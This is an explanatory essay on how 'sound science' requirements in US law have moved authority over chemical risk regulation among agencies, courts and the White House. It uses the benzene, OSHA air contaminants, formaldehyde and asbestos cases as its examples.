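# How Sound Science Requirements Have Shifted Authority over Risky Technology

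## What a sound science requirement is and who can be its judge

A sound science requirement is a legal or political condition that allows a government to make or keep a rule only if the rule's scientific basis meets a stated standard. In the United States, Congress has written such conditions into statutes, judges have read them into statutes that did not state them, and presidents have imposed them by executive order. Some trade treaties impose similar conditions on countries. The conditions apply mostly to hazards whose harm people cannot directly observe at everyday levels, such as a solvent in workshop air or a residue in food.

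The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, contains a typical sound science requirement. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evaluates a chemical under the act, the evaluation must be consistent with the "best available science". This phrase appears in several US statutes and obliges agencies to use the strongest evidence existing at the time. The judge of adequacy is the person or body whose finding settles in practice whether an evaluation meets the requirement. That role can pass to another person or body without any change to the law's wording.

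### From statute to courtroom

Congress starts the process by passing a statute that gives an agency a broadly worded task. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, EPA acts against chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". The agency has to turn those words into a rule a factory can follow, often a maximum concentration in air or water.

A regulatory agency's scientists begin with a risk assessment, an estimate of how likely and how large a harm is at a given exposure. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book, divides this work into four steps: determining whether a chemical causes the harm, how the chance of harm grows with the dose, how much of the chemical people take in, and how large and how uncertain the risk is. The report treats deciding what to do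 about the risk as a separate job, called risk management. The agency's leaders, whom the president appoints, make that decision by considering the estimate along with engineering data and social, economic and political concerns.

The agency then publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, takes public comments (usually for at least 30 days) and answers them when it issues the final rule. Significant rules also go to the White House for review, both as proposals and in final form. There, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) checks the agency's cost-benefit analysis and whether the rule fits the president's policy preferences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, President Reagan set up this review in 1981, and a Clinton order of 1993 still governs it.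 In an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), President Trump extended the review to agencies that Congress had set up to be independent of the White House.

Once the rule is final, people it harms can sue. In judicial review, a court examines whether the agency acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons, and it can strike down a rule that it finds arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. Congress can also overturn a rule by joint resolution. So a staff toxicologist, a political appointee, a White House economist and a federal judge may each review the same rat study, and any of them may find it inadequate.

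### Four things a requirement can fix

People who argue over sound science often run together four separate matters:

1. The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and to lose if it falls short.
2. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be.
3. The judge of adequacy is whoever decides, in practice, that the evidence is or is not good enough.
4. The default is what the law allows or forbids while the evidence is missing or in dispute.

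An invented example shows how much each of these matters. Suppose furniture workers breathe a solvent called veltrane at 1 part per million (ppm). Rats that breathed it at 100 ppm developed extra tumors, and no study of workers is large enough to help. The agency wants a limit of 0.1 ppm. Its own scientists think it 60 percent likely that veltrane at 1 ppm causes more cancer than the statute allows. (Real agencies seldom put one figure on such a belief, but a single figure makes the example easier to follow.) Suppose too that the agency must show this danger with 75 percent confidence, as judged by those scientists, and that workshops may carry on as before until it does. Because 60 percent falls short of 75, the agency cannot set the limit.

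If the burden moves to the manufacturer and nothing else changes, the manufacturer must show with 75 percent confidence that 1 ppm is safe enough. The same scientists, using the same rat data, are 40 percent confident that it is, so the manufacturer loses and the limit takes effect.

Alternatively, the burden could stay with the agency and the standard could drop to "more likely than not", so that a 60 percent probability of harm would be enough. When the standard is 50 percent, it hardly matters who carries the burden, because one side or the other will nearly always meet the standard. When it is 75 percent, neither side can prove its case if the probability of harm is between 25 and 75 percent, so whoever carries the burden loses. Disputes over small doses tend to fall in that range.

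If the original terms are restored and only the judge is replaced, the limit can pass without a new experiment. An outside panel that takes the rat tumors more seriously than the agency's staff do, and puts the likelihood at 80 percent, would approve it.

The default determines workers' exposure until the proceeding ends. Suppose the proceeding lasts six years and the agency loses. Under the original default, workers breathe 1 ppm throughout. If a provisional limit of 0.1 ppm applies while the question is open, they breathe a tenth as much for those six years, even though the agency eventually loses. The provisional limit also removes the manufacturer's incentive to prolong the proceeding and gives it one to finish.

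### Why the science rarely settles the matter

The 60 percent in the example cannot come from the rat data alone, because the rats breathed a hundred times what the workers breathe. To get from the rats' exposure to the workers', assessors use a dose-response model, a mathematical curve that turns an exposure into an estimated risk, often beyond the range of the data. Suppose 20 percent of the rats developed tumors because of the exposure. If risk is proportional to dose, the workers' risk is a hundredth of that, which is 0.2 percent, or 2,000 cases per million. If risk rises with the square of the dose, it is 20 cases per million. If the body can cope with exposures up to some threshold above 1 ppm, it is zero. All three curves fit the rat result.

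For real chemicals the gap can be far wider. *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1995), cites risk estimates for the same intake of saccharin that ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancer cases per million. The estimates differed about a millionfold only because they used different curves.

In *Science and trans-science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) calculated how many mice it would take to detect the genetic effect of a low dose of radiation. High-dose experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly dose that standard-setters then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half a percent. Confirming this directly at the 95 percent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Even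 then, finding no effect would show only that one was improbable, because no finite experiment can prove an exposure harmless.

Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific, meaning that they are questions of fact, stated in scientific language, that science cannot answer. Another of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers had estimated it at about one in ten million per reactor per year, and checking that figure by experience would mean running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. A letter to the same journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for the default because waiting for better evidence makes sense if that evidence can arrive. If it cannot, waiting "until the science is in" means waiting forever.

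Weinberg thought scientists should settle strictly scientific questions by their own procedures. Other questions should go to ordinary politics or to hearings at which opposing sides argue before a neutral body, and the public had a right to take part. He thought the scientist's particular duty was to say where the science stopped.

That point is hard to find because it comes up many times in one assessment. Wagner follows an imaginary agency as it sets a drinking-water limit for a carcinogen. The agency must choose whether to count benign tumors or only malignant ones. Animal tests then provide a finding at high doses, but the agency must choose a curve to estimate the risk at low doses and decide how much more sensitive people are than rodents (regulators often assume a hundredfold). Researchers can then measure how much water an adult drinks.

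These choices are only partly matters of policy, because biology rules out some curves and makes others more plausible. A later National Research Council committee, which Wagner quotes, argued that current data and theory supported the straight line for most carcinogens better than its rivals. But the committee also said that the line was more cautious than most alternatives, and that preferring caution under uncertainty was a policy judgment. The Council had already recommended in 1983 that agencies settle such choices in advance, in written guidelines, to avoid repeating the same dispute over every chemical.

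### The science charade

Weinberg asked scientists to mark where science ends. Wagner argued in 1995 that agencies obscure that boundary by making policy choices where the evidence stops and then presenting the result as a scientific finding. She called this the science charade. It is sometimes unintentional, as when officials misunderstand the limits of risk assessment and hand the whole task to scientists. In other cases, officials know they are making a policy choice, or make it before they look for studies.

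Her best example is the air standard for ozone that EPA revised in 1979. The agency's scientists could not agree on a number, and defensible values ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 ppm. EPA's head, Douglas Costle, picked 0.12 after pressure from White House staff worried about the economy and from health advocates inside the agency. He later called the decision "a value judgment". The official explanation contained fifteen pages of scientific justification and, near the end, four sentences on the economic effects. Industry and environmental groups both sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the standard, finding that EPA had weighed the relevant studies rationally.

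EPA had some excuse, because its lawyers read the Clean Air Act as forbidding any weighing of cost, and the same court soon agreed. An honest account of the decision might therefore have led a court to overturn it. Wagner also thinks judges reward the pretense more generally, because they demand a detailed technical justification and then mostly defer to it, so an agency is safest when its policy looks like science. The Supreme Court's 1980 benzene ruling added to this pressure by requiring the workplace safety agency to prove a significant risk.

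It is harder to say how common the charade is. Wagner believed it ran through virtually every toxics rule since the late 1970s, but she acknowledged that few rules have a history as well documented as ozone's. The broader evidence is indirect. The political scientist Mark Rushefsky, whom she cites, compared the cancer guidelines that successive administrations issued between 1976 and 1984. All read as science, but they shifted predictably with the party in power.

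### The case for such requirements, and the worry

If agencies do pass off policy as science, it is reasonable to want someone to check them. Studies can be wrong because of fraud, carelessness or unnoticed bias, and an agency may rely on the ones that suit its mission. Rules also cost money, and the people who pay are often not the people the rules protect. When a federal appeals court threw out a consumer-safety rule on formaldehyde foam insulation in 1983, it took the moderate position that "it is not good science to rely on a single experiment".

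Wagner quotes a finding that the Consumer Product Safety Commission did not try to regulate another toxic product in the eight years after the ruling. The ruling may not be the whole cause, but the pattern extends beyond the commission. By her count, agencies working under science-based statutes had by 1987 issued standards for fewer than 15 percent of the toxic substances that needed them. The count is rough because it assumes that every chemical Congress's technology office considered a significant candidate for regulation needed a standard. Still, when Congress told agencies to require the best available pollution controls instead, without first proving a safe level, they issued about three times as many standards in the same time.

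Another question is whether bad science is common enough to justify the delay. In a later article, *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, Wagner (2003) argued that reformers had no meaningful evidence that unsound studies regularly find their way into rules. Her targets included the Data Quality Act, which lets outsiders petition agencies to correct published information. She thought critics really objected to what she called the rebuttal problem, in which agencies start from a protective assumption but nobody has said how much evidence it takes to displace it. In the terms used above, the default is clear but the standard of proof for leaving it is not, so whoever judges whether the evidence is adequate gets to set that standard.

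### The possible judges

Agency scientists are the first to judge whether the science is sound, because they write the risk assessment. Outside expert panels review the assessment, and appointees decide how much weight to give the scientists and the panels. All three have recently disagreed with one another over formaldehyde, which manufacturers use in composite wood, plastics and adhesives.

EPA's toxicity program, the Integrated Risk Information System, had estimated formaldehyde's cancer risk per unit in air, treating risk as rising in a straight line with exposure. A panel of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the draft in 2023. Two federal advisory committees also looked at evidence for EPA's chemicals office, one of them between 2022 and 2023. The other, the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, met in May 2024 and concluded that the office should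 not use the cancer figure and that most of what it had heard favored a threshold below which formaldehyde would not cause cancer. The agency's leaders at the time told staff to use the figure anyway, and the final evaluation of January 2025 did so. Under their successors, EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) proposed dropping the separate cancer estimate, reasoning that air too weak in formaldehyde to irritate the eyes and airways would not cause cancer either. The new threshold was 0.3 ppm. According to *EPA Proposes Threshold for Formaldehyde Risk* (2025), from the industrial hygienists' association AIHA, EPA no longer expected to find an unreasonable risk in some workplace uses, though it still held that formaldehyde as a whole posed one.

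Researchers on reproductive health and the environment at the University of California, San Francisco, objected in *EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (UCSF PRHE, 2025) that the draft closely tracked what the chemical industry's trade association had argued in May 2024 and abandoned values that the National Academies had reviewed. A commentary in the National Law Review countered that the new number was closer to those of other regulators and to the advisory committee's own comments. The threshold is not wrong just because the industry argued for one first, and the committee had made specific criticisms, noting that some studies behind the companion estimate for harms other than cancer relied on questionnaires that people filled in themselves. But each side has a panel to cite, and in both 2024 and 2025 the appointees chose which panel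 to believe, which made them the judges of whether the science was adequate.

The White House can act as judge through OIRA, which can hold up a rule over its analysis before the public sees it. Courts become the judge when someone sues, and how closely they review the agency's decision depends on deference, the practice of accepting an agency's judgment unless it is unreasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on what ambiguous statutes mean, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over the environmental review of a railway, the Court insisted on substantial deference. Bendisz (2026) notes that the two decisions are at first hard to reconcile. The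 usual answer, given in another commentary in the National Law Review, is that judges decide what the law means and agency experts make the scientific predictions. A "best available science" requirement involves both, because what the phrase means is a question of law and whether a given study qualifies is a question of science. A litigant who dislikes the study therefore does better to argue about what the phrase means.

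Some judges sit outside the national government. A country that wants to sell food abroad can ask a World Trade Organization panel to rule on whether another country's food-safety measure rests on a proper risk assessment. Sometimes the judge is the regulated firm itself, which runs the tests and decides whether the results are bad enough to trigger a duty. This is true of a chemical company that must report evidence of substantial risk, and of an AI developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities.

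## Benzene: a court requires proof of significant risk

In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Labor Department agency that sets workplace safety limits, presumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1980 in a case about benzene, a liquid that evaporates easily and goes into motor fuel, solvents, detergents and pesticides. At the time, more than a million American workers breathed extra benzene on the job.

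The case depended on how two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 fit together. Congress defined a standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". A separate provision on toxic materials required the Secretary of Labor to choose the standard that best protects every worker from material harm over a working life, "to the extent feasible" and on the "best available evidence".

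### The 1978 limit

OSHA's first benzene limit, adopted in 1971 from a voluntary consensus standard, was 10 ppm averaged over an eight-hour day. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), OSHA's research arm, considered that low enough to prevent blood disorders. Cancer was a newer concern, and in 1976 NIOSH declared the link between benzene and leukemia proven. But the evidence came from workers who had breathed far more than 10 ppm, and NIOSH still had no data on how the risk changed with the dose.

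A study of two Ohio factories seemed to fill that gap a year later. Seven of 748 workers had died of leukemia, about five times the normal number, and the investigators reported, wrongly, that exposures had generally stayed below 15 ppm. Justice John Paul Stevens (1980) recounted in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* that they had relied on a 1946 report on one factory, written when inspectors considered 100 ppm safe. A 1948 report on the other factory recorded well over 100 ppm, and up to 1,000 in some areas. Before the error came out, OSHA had issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm, partly because of the study, and a federal appeals court had blocked the limit.

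That left one study that found extra leukemia at low exposures. Dow Chemical counted three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be expected, and the three had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm of benzene. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and nobody in the groups with much higher benzene exposures had died of leukemia.

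OSHA did not think it needed such proof. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level until someone demonstrated one, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve and afford. When it proposed a permanent limit, OSHA therefore asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. A NIOSH official testified that if benzene causes leukemia, "exposure really is almost moot". Even the figure of 1 ppm had little to do with benzene's effects. NIOSH had first chosen it for another chemical, vinyl chloride, because it was about the lowest level that simple instruments could detect.

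At the hearings, an industry witness presented a dose-response curve implying that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the curve, partly because it thought the exposure records were too poor to support one, and said it had to choose the most protective level in any case. The final rule, issued in February 1978, set the limit at 1 ppm. OSHA estimated that the rule would lower the exposure of 35,000 workers and cost employers $266 million in equipment, up to $205 million in first-year operating costs and about $34 million a year after that. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, sued along with producers and users of benzene, and the appeals court struck the rule down.

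### Where Stevens found the test

The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court in July 1980 by five votes to four, but no opinion had a majority. Stevens wrote for himself, Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart, and Justice Lewis Powell joined most of what he wrote.

Stevens took the test from the definition of a standard. Because every standard must be reasonably necessary for "safe" employment, he reasoned, OSHA must first find that the workplace is unsafe. People drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe, so "safe" cannot mean free of all risk. OSHA must therefore find that a significant risk exists and that a new limit would remove or reduce it. The toxic-materials provision, which demands the most protective feasible limit, applies only after OSHA has made that finding.

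Stevens supported this reading with the history of the act. The Senate had changed "any" impairment of health to "material" impairment after Senator Dominick complained that the original wording might cover mosquito bites. OSHA itself had tolerated small risks by requiring no medical examinations below 0.5 ppm. NIOSH had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and Stevens worried that if slight evidence about any of them justified the lowest feasible limit, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit. He suggested that Congress might not have the constitutional power to give an agency that much authority.

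Stevens then placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show with substantial evidence that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. In principle, this burden was much lighter than the one industry had carried under the agency's policy, which required something close to certainty. Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty". It could make cautious assumptions about carcinogens as long as reputable scientists supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests below the legal limit, and use the results to lower the limit later.

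Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly is not significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor that is 2 percent benzene kills one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times the first. Stevens left OSHA to draw the line between them and conceded in a footnote that its choice would rest largely on policy.

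The industry witness's estimate comes close to the higher figure. Two deaths every six years is 15 deaths over a 45-year working life, or one for every 2,000 of the 30,000 workers if the same people stay throughout. OSHA could perhaps have accepted its opponents' number, called it significant and kept its rule. Stevens considered whether the agency's explanation could be read this way, but OSHA had never said so. He expressed no opinion on what findings the evidence could support. The rule was struck down because OSHA had not made the required finding.

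### The other four opinions

Burger agreed but stressed the limits of the courts' role. Once OSHA had considered the facts, he wrote, the Secretary of Labor was entitled to decide whether a risk was significant, even if others thought the policy imprudent. He was somewhat uneasy about the requirement that the agency quantify risk well enough to explain it, writing, "Precisely what this means is difficult to say."

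Powell thought OSHA had at least tried to prove its case, though he found on balance that it had failed. He would have let the agency rely on expert opinion when no known method could produce a reasonable estimate. But he would also have required it to show that a rule's costs bore a reasonable relation to its benefits, a question Stevens had left open. A year later, in the cotton dust case, the Supreme Court rejected Powell's view. The Court held that once OSHA has found a significant risk, the agency need only show that the limit is feasible and need not weigh costs against benefits.

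Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought the Constitution required Congress to decide the central question of whether the government may disregard the statistical possibility of future deaths because preventing them costs too much. Congress had instead written "to the extent feasible", which he called "a legislative mirage" because each senator could read into it whatever he liked. He would have struck down the toxic-materials provision for substances with no known or achievable safe level, returning the choice from the agency and judges to Congress. No other justice joined him.

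Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by Justices Brennan, White and Blackmun. His legal objection was that a general phrase in a list of definitions cannot override a specific command elsewhere in the same act. Members of Congress had debated the toxic-materials provision at length without ever mentioning the definition.

Marshall's practical objection was that direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm did not exist and would not become available in the foreseeable future. Leukemia can appear anywhere from two to more than twenty years after exposure, employers had kept few records of past levels, and workplaces had only recently come down toward 10 ppm. If the Court demanded a number anyway, he argued, OSHA would either do nothing or mislead the public by presenting speculative assumptions as a realistic assessment, and workers would meanwhile bear the consequences of the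 uncertainty. Misleading the public in this way is close to what Wagner later called the science charade.

Stevens answered that OSHA had not shown that estimating the risk was impossible, and that it had refused to make an estimate at least partly because it believed only absolute safety was acceptable. The agency had said as much when it rejected the industry curve. Marshall acknowledged that the ruling might prove mild, because OSHA could issue exactly the same rule again if courts accepted rough estimates built on cautious assumptions.

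### The same limit, seven years later

OSHA did so in September 1987. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) set the limit at 1 ppm over eight hours, with a short-term limit of 5 ppm, the same limits as in 1978. NIOSH had warned during the rulemaking that the eight-hour limit alone would not protect workers enough.

The main change was that OSHA now had an estimate of the risk. In 1978 it had no animal evidence, because nobody had managed to induce leukemia in laboratory animals with benzene. By 1987 it had an animal study and more data on workers. According to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), in the industrial hygienists' magazine The Synergist, OSHA predicted 10 deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed at 1 ppm. If risk is proportional to dose, that implies about 100 per 1,000 at the old limit of 10 ppm. Even the new limit left a risk ten times the one Stevens had suggested a reasonable person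 might find significant. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it judged that industry could not feasibly go lower.

The 1987 estimate was also at least twenty times higher than the industry witness's figure, converted to a working lifetime as above. Much of that gap comes from the choice of curve and exposure records. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* used three studies of workers, whose results for exposure at 10 ppm ranged from 44 to 152 excess leukemia deaths.

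The same study estimated that about 9,600 workers breathed between 1 and 10 ppm during the years when the lower limit was not in force, and 370 breathed more than 10. OSHA's figure allows a rough estimate of the resulting deaths among the 9,600. If they averaged 5 ppm, which is 4 ppm above the lower limit, for the nine years from 1978 to 1987, they were overexposed for a fifth of a working life. Each worker's extra risk would then be about 8 in 1,000, and the group would suffer about 77 extra deaths. If they averaged 3 ppm, the total would be about 38. The lower figure may be nearer the truth, because in the petrochemical industry's own survey most workers above 1 ppm were below 5. Both estimates assume that risk rises in a straight line with exposure, which the parties had disputed.

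### Limits for 428 substances at once

Benzene was one of thousands of chemicals, and by 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances. It calculated that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades. In 1989 it tried to speed up the process by issuing a single rule for 428 substances, using recommendations from ACGIH, a professional body of industrial hygienists. The rule lowered 212 existing limits and created 164 new ones. OSHA estimated that the changes would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

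Industry groups sued, and so did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, which thought many of the limits were too weak. In July 1992 the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the whole rule in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*. Judge Fay, writing for the court, accepted that OSHA could deal with many substances in one proceeding, but held that it had to support each limit with separate evidence, including at least some estimate of the risk. OSHA had cited no study for aluminum welding fumes, and for bismuth telluride it seemed to have relied on a single study in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the new limit.

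Fay also found that OSHA had not protected some workers enough. OSHA still expected 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at its limit for carbon tetrachloride and 40 at its limit for vinyl bromide, yet it had not claimed that lower limits were infeasible. It blamed a shortage of time and staff.

OSHA argued that scientists had developed no dose-response models for most of the chemicals that do not cause cancer. Fay replied that the agency had estimated the harm from lead and from cotton dust. He also criticized its use of safety factors, the common practice of setting a limit at some fraction of the dose at which studies find harm or no effect. OSHA had not explained how it chose the factor for each substance, and Fay thought the method too similar to its reasoning about benzene. He read the 1980 decision more narrowly than Stevens's words required, holding that OSHA could not set a limit below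 the level that the evidence supported, although Stevens had allowed the agency to risk overprotecting workers.

OSHA (1993) reported that the court had delayed enforcing its decision, at the agency's request, while the government considered an appeal. The decision stood, and the old limits, mostly from 1971, came back into force. If the rule would have prevented even a tenth of the 683 deaths a year that OSHA estimated, the decision led to more deaths in two years than the benzene delay did in nine, by the rough calculation above. Nobody can check OSHA's total closely, because the agency had not published the supporting estimates for individual substances.

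### How much of the delay comes from the ruling

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, with individual times ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The average was 70 months for standards completed in the 1980s, 118 for those in the 1990s, and 91 for those in the 2000s.

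These figures cannot show how much the benzene ruling slowed OSHA, because the series begins after it. Comparisons within the series suggest that other causes mattered a great deal. Safety standards, on hazards such as scaffolds and unguarded machinery, took about eight and a half years on average. Health standards took about six years and four months, although they usually require the quantitative risk assessments that followed the benzene case. Health standards were faster partly because Congress or a court had set a timetable for 6 of the 23 health standards and only 3 of the 35 safety standards. Those nine standards took four years and seven months on average, about half as long as the rest.

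OSHA was slow to regulate explosive dust even though the danger was hardly in doubt. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labor policy, that federal accident investigators had recommended a rule after dust explosions killed workers in several states. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. Nearly six years after the recommendation, OSHA still had no rule.

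The people GAO interviewed blamed the delays mainly on three things. First, Congress and successive presidents had added procedures since 1980, including cost-benefit analysis, White House review and, for some rules, panels of small businesses that add about eight months. Second, priorities changed with each new set of appointees. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 standards staff, rather than the typical five, on a rule about repetitive strain and other muscle and joint injuries, and work on other rules suffered. Congress then canceled the finished rule. Third, courts scrutinize OSHA's evidence closely, as Congress had required in the 1970 act, ten years before the benzene case.

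Advocates on the workers' side put more weight on politics. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Why OSHA Can't Regulate* blamed thirty years of attacks by business, conservative think tanks and members of Congress. The benzene case fits a mixed explanation. GAO dates the start of the second benzene rulemaking to July 1983, three years after the Supreme Court ruled, and the rule took a little over four years to complete. The need for a risk estimate may explain much of the time the rulemaking took, but it explains less of the three-year delay before it began, when a new administration skeptical of regulation was choosing OSHA's priorities.

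Still, the rulings affected how OSHA works. The agency now generally prepares a quantitative risk assessment for every health standard. Labor officials told GAO that the 1992 decision discouraged them from combining substances in one rule again. OSHA officials also said the benzene decision had, in effect, required medical and scientific certainty, although Stevens had written that it did not. Several outside experts thought defeats in court had made the agency try to write rules that no judge could overturn. OSHA officials denied this, saying the agency expects lawsuits and does not try to make its rules "bulletproof".

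Their caution had some basis, because OSHA could lose in court even when it produced numbers. In 1983 it issued an emergency limit for asbestos and estimated that six months under it would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. An appeals court found the projection too uncertain to prove the "grave danger" that the act requires for emergency limits. OSHA issued no other emergency limit in the period GAO reviewed.

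### Was the estimate worth the wait?

Defenders of the ruling can argue that it made OSHA do work the agency should already have done. In 1978 OSHA wanted employers to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to reach a level chosen with another chemical in mind, and it could not say whether the benefit would be two lives or two thousand. The 1987 estimate gave workers and employers a measure of the danger and showed that 1 ppm was still far from safe. It also gave OSHA a rule that lasted. The test did not stop the agency from acting on other carcinogens. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) used animal and human data to cut the limit for a chemical used in making synthetic rubber from 1,000 ppm to 1 ppm, though the work took nearly 13 years.

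The argument against the delay is that the risk estimate did not change the benzene limit. Better data would probably have arrived anyway, since researchers were already studying benzene, and OSHA could have issued a rough estimate in 1978. Both its refusal to do so and the Court's response contributed to the loss. The estimate has not led to a lower limit since then, either. *Study benzene reduces cell count in workers*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reported that outside experts called for a review of the 1 ppm limit after a later study of exposed workers, and that NIOSH had recommended 0.1 ppm. The current federal code (eCFR) still sets the limit at 1 ppm.

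Most of the harm from the delay came from keeping exposure at 10 ppm legal while OSHA gathered its evidence. If the courts had left the 1978 limit in force and ordered the agency to justify it within a fixed time, workers would have been protected while OSHA produced its public estimate of the risk. If that estimate had turned out to be tiny, employers would have wasted money on controls. In fact, OSHA required those controls in 1987 anyway.

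## Asbestos: a statute that demands risk findings, before and after reform

In 1979, while the benzene case was on its way to the Supreme Court, EPA announced that it was considering rules on asbestos, a fibrous mineral then common in insulation, cement, brake linings and fireproof clothing. Workers who breathed asbestos dust developed lung cancer, asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs) and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs and abdomen). EPA planned to use the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let it regulate a substance from mining to disposal, whereas OSHA could regulate only workplaces. EPA issued a ban in 1989. A court overturned most of the ban in 1991, although it did not dispute that asbestos causes cancer.

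### Section 6 and the 1989 ban

Section 6 of the act gave EPA the power to restrict chemicals already on the market. Under the 1976 version, EPA first had to find a "reasonable basis to conclude" that making, using or discarding a chemical presented an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Congress did not define "unreasonable", but it required EPA to consider the chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes and the cost to the economy alongside the harm. EPA then had to choose from a list of remedies, from a ban to warning labels, and protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". If someone sued, the court had to strike the rule down unless substantial evidence in the record supported it.

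EPA spent ten years on asbestos. A panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any exposure, whatever the type or size of the fiber. In 1986 it declared the risk unreasonable. The 1989 rule phased out nearly all asbestos products in three stages. EPA estimated that this would save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, and would cost between $450 million and $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. That is $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life saved.

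### What the court found missing

Asbestos companies and their trade groups sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Judge Jerry Smith, writing for the court in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), objected mainly that EPA had compared only two situations, no further regulation and no asbestos at all. It had not calculated how many lives better labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost. The five options for a ban that EPA had considered differed only in their dates.

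Smith read section 6 as ranking remedies by how burdensome they were. EPA had to start with the least burdensome, work out the costs and benefits of each, and impose a ban only if it could show that nothing milder would reduce the risk enough. A ban therefore carried the heaviest burden of proof. EPA had skipped the intermediate remedies because it believed that no exposure to asbestos was free of risk. Smith answered, much as Stevens had answered OSHA, that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

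Smith also criticized EPA for counting only the lives saved over thirteen years and treating all later ones as "unquantified benefits", although a twenty-year-old starting work in 1991 would still be at risk for decades after 2000. The agency then used those uncounted lives to defend expensive parts of the rule. The ban on asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. Smith accepted that unquantified benefits might decide a close case, but not that they could justify a cost of any size.

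Pipe accounted for more than a quarter of the rule's cost and at most 2 percent of the lives it would save. The other products together cost roughly $2.2 million to $4 million per life saved on the discounted figures, so the pipe example made the ban look worse than it was on average. Extending the thirteen-year limit, one of Smith's corrections, would have raised EPA's total of lives saved. Another, discounting each death from the date of injury instead of the date of exposure, would have lowered it. At 3 percent a year, a death thirty years after exposure counts for about 0.4 of a death today. EPA never redid the estimate, so the combined effect of the two corrections is unknown.

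Smith's argument about substitutes was stronger. EPA conceded that manufacturers would replace asbestos with some known carcinogens, but it refused to estimate the harm they would cause, arguing that it should not have to assess every substitute before acting on a well-established danger. Smith replied that without an estimate EPA could not show that its ban would make workplaces safer at all. For products with no substitute yet, the agency had promised temporary waivers. But a company had to convince EPA that it deserved one, and Smith would not let the agency use the waivers to lighten its own burden of justifying the ban.

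He also faulted EPA for not disclosing until after the hearings closed that it had used "analogous exposure" data, figures borrowed from comparable situations, to estimate the benefits of banning certain products. For some products, these estimates made up most of the analysis.

EPA lost because it had to prove so many things, not because the standard of proof for any one of them was high. Smith acknowledged that substantial evidence can be less than the weight of the evidence. Most of what EPA had to prove concerned the cost and effect of remedies it did not want to use, so more studies of asbestos and cancer would not have helped.

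### After the ruling

The court sent the rule back to EPA, which was free to try again. The agency could also still ban products that manufacturers had already abandoned, as the court restated in its later clarification in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. EPA did not reissue the wider ban. Rothschild (2024), in a Harvard environmental law journal, wrote that the act was long considered "a dead letter" after the asbestos defeat because EPA never again tried to use it to ban a chemical.

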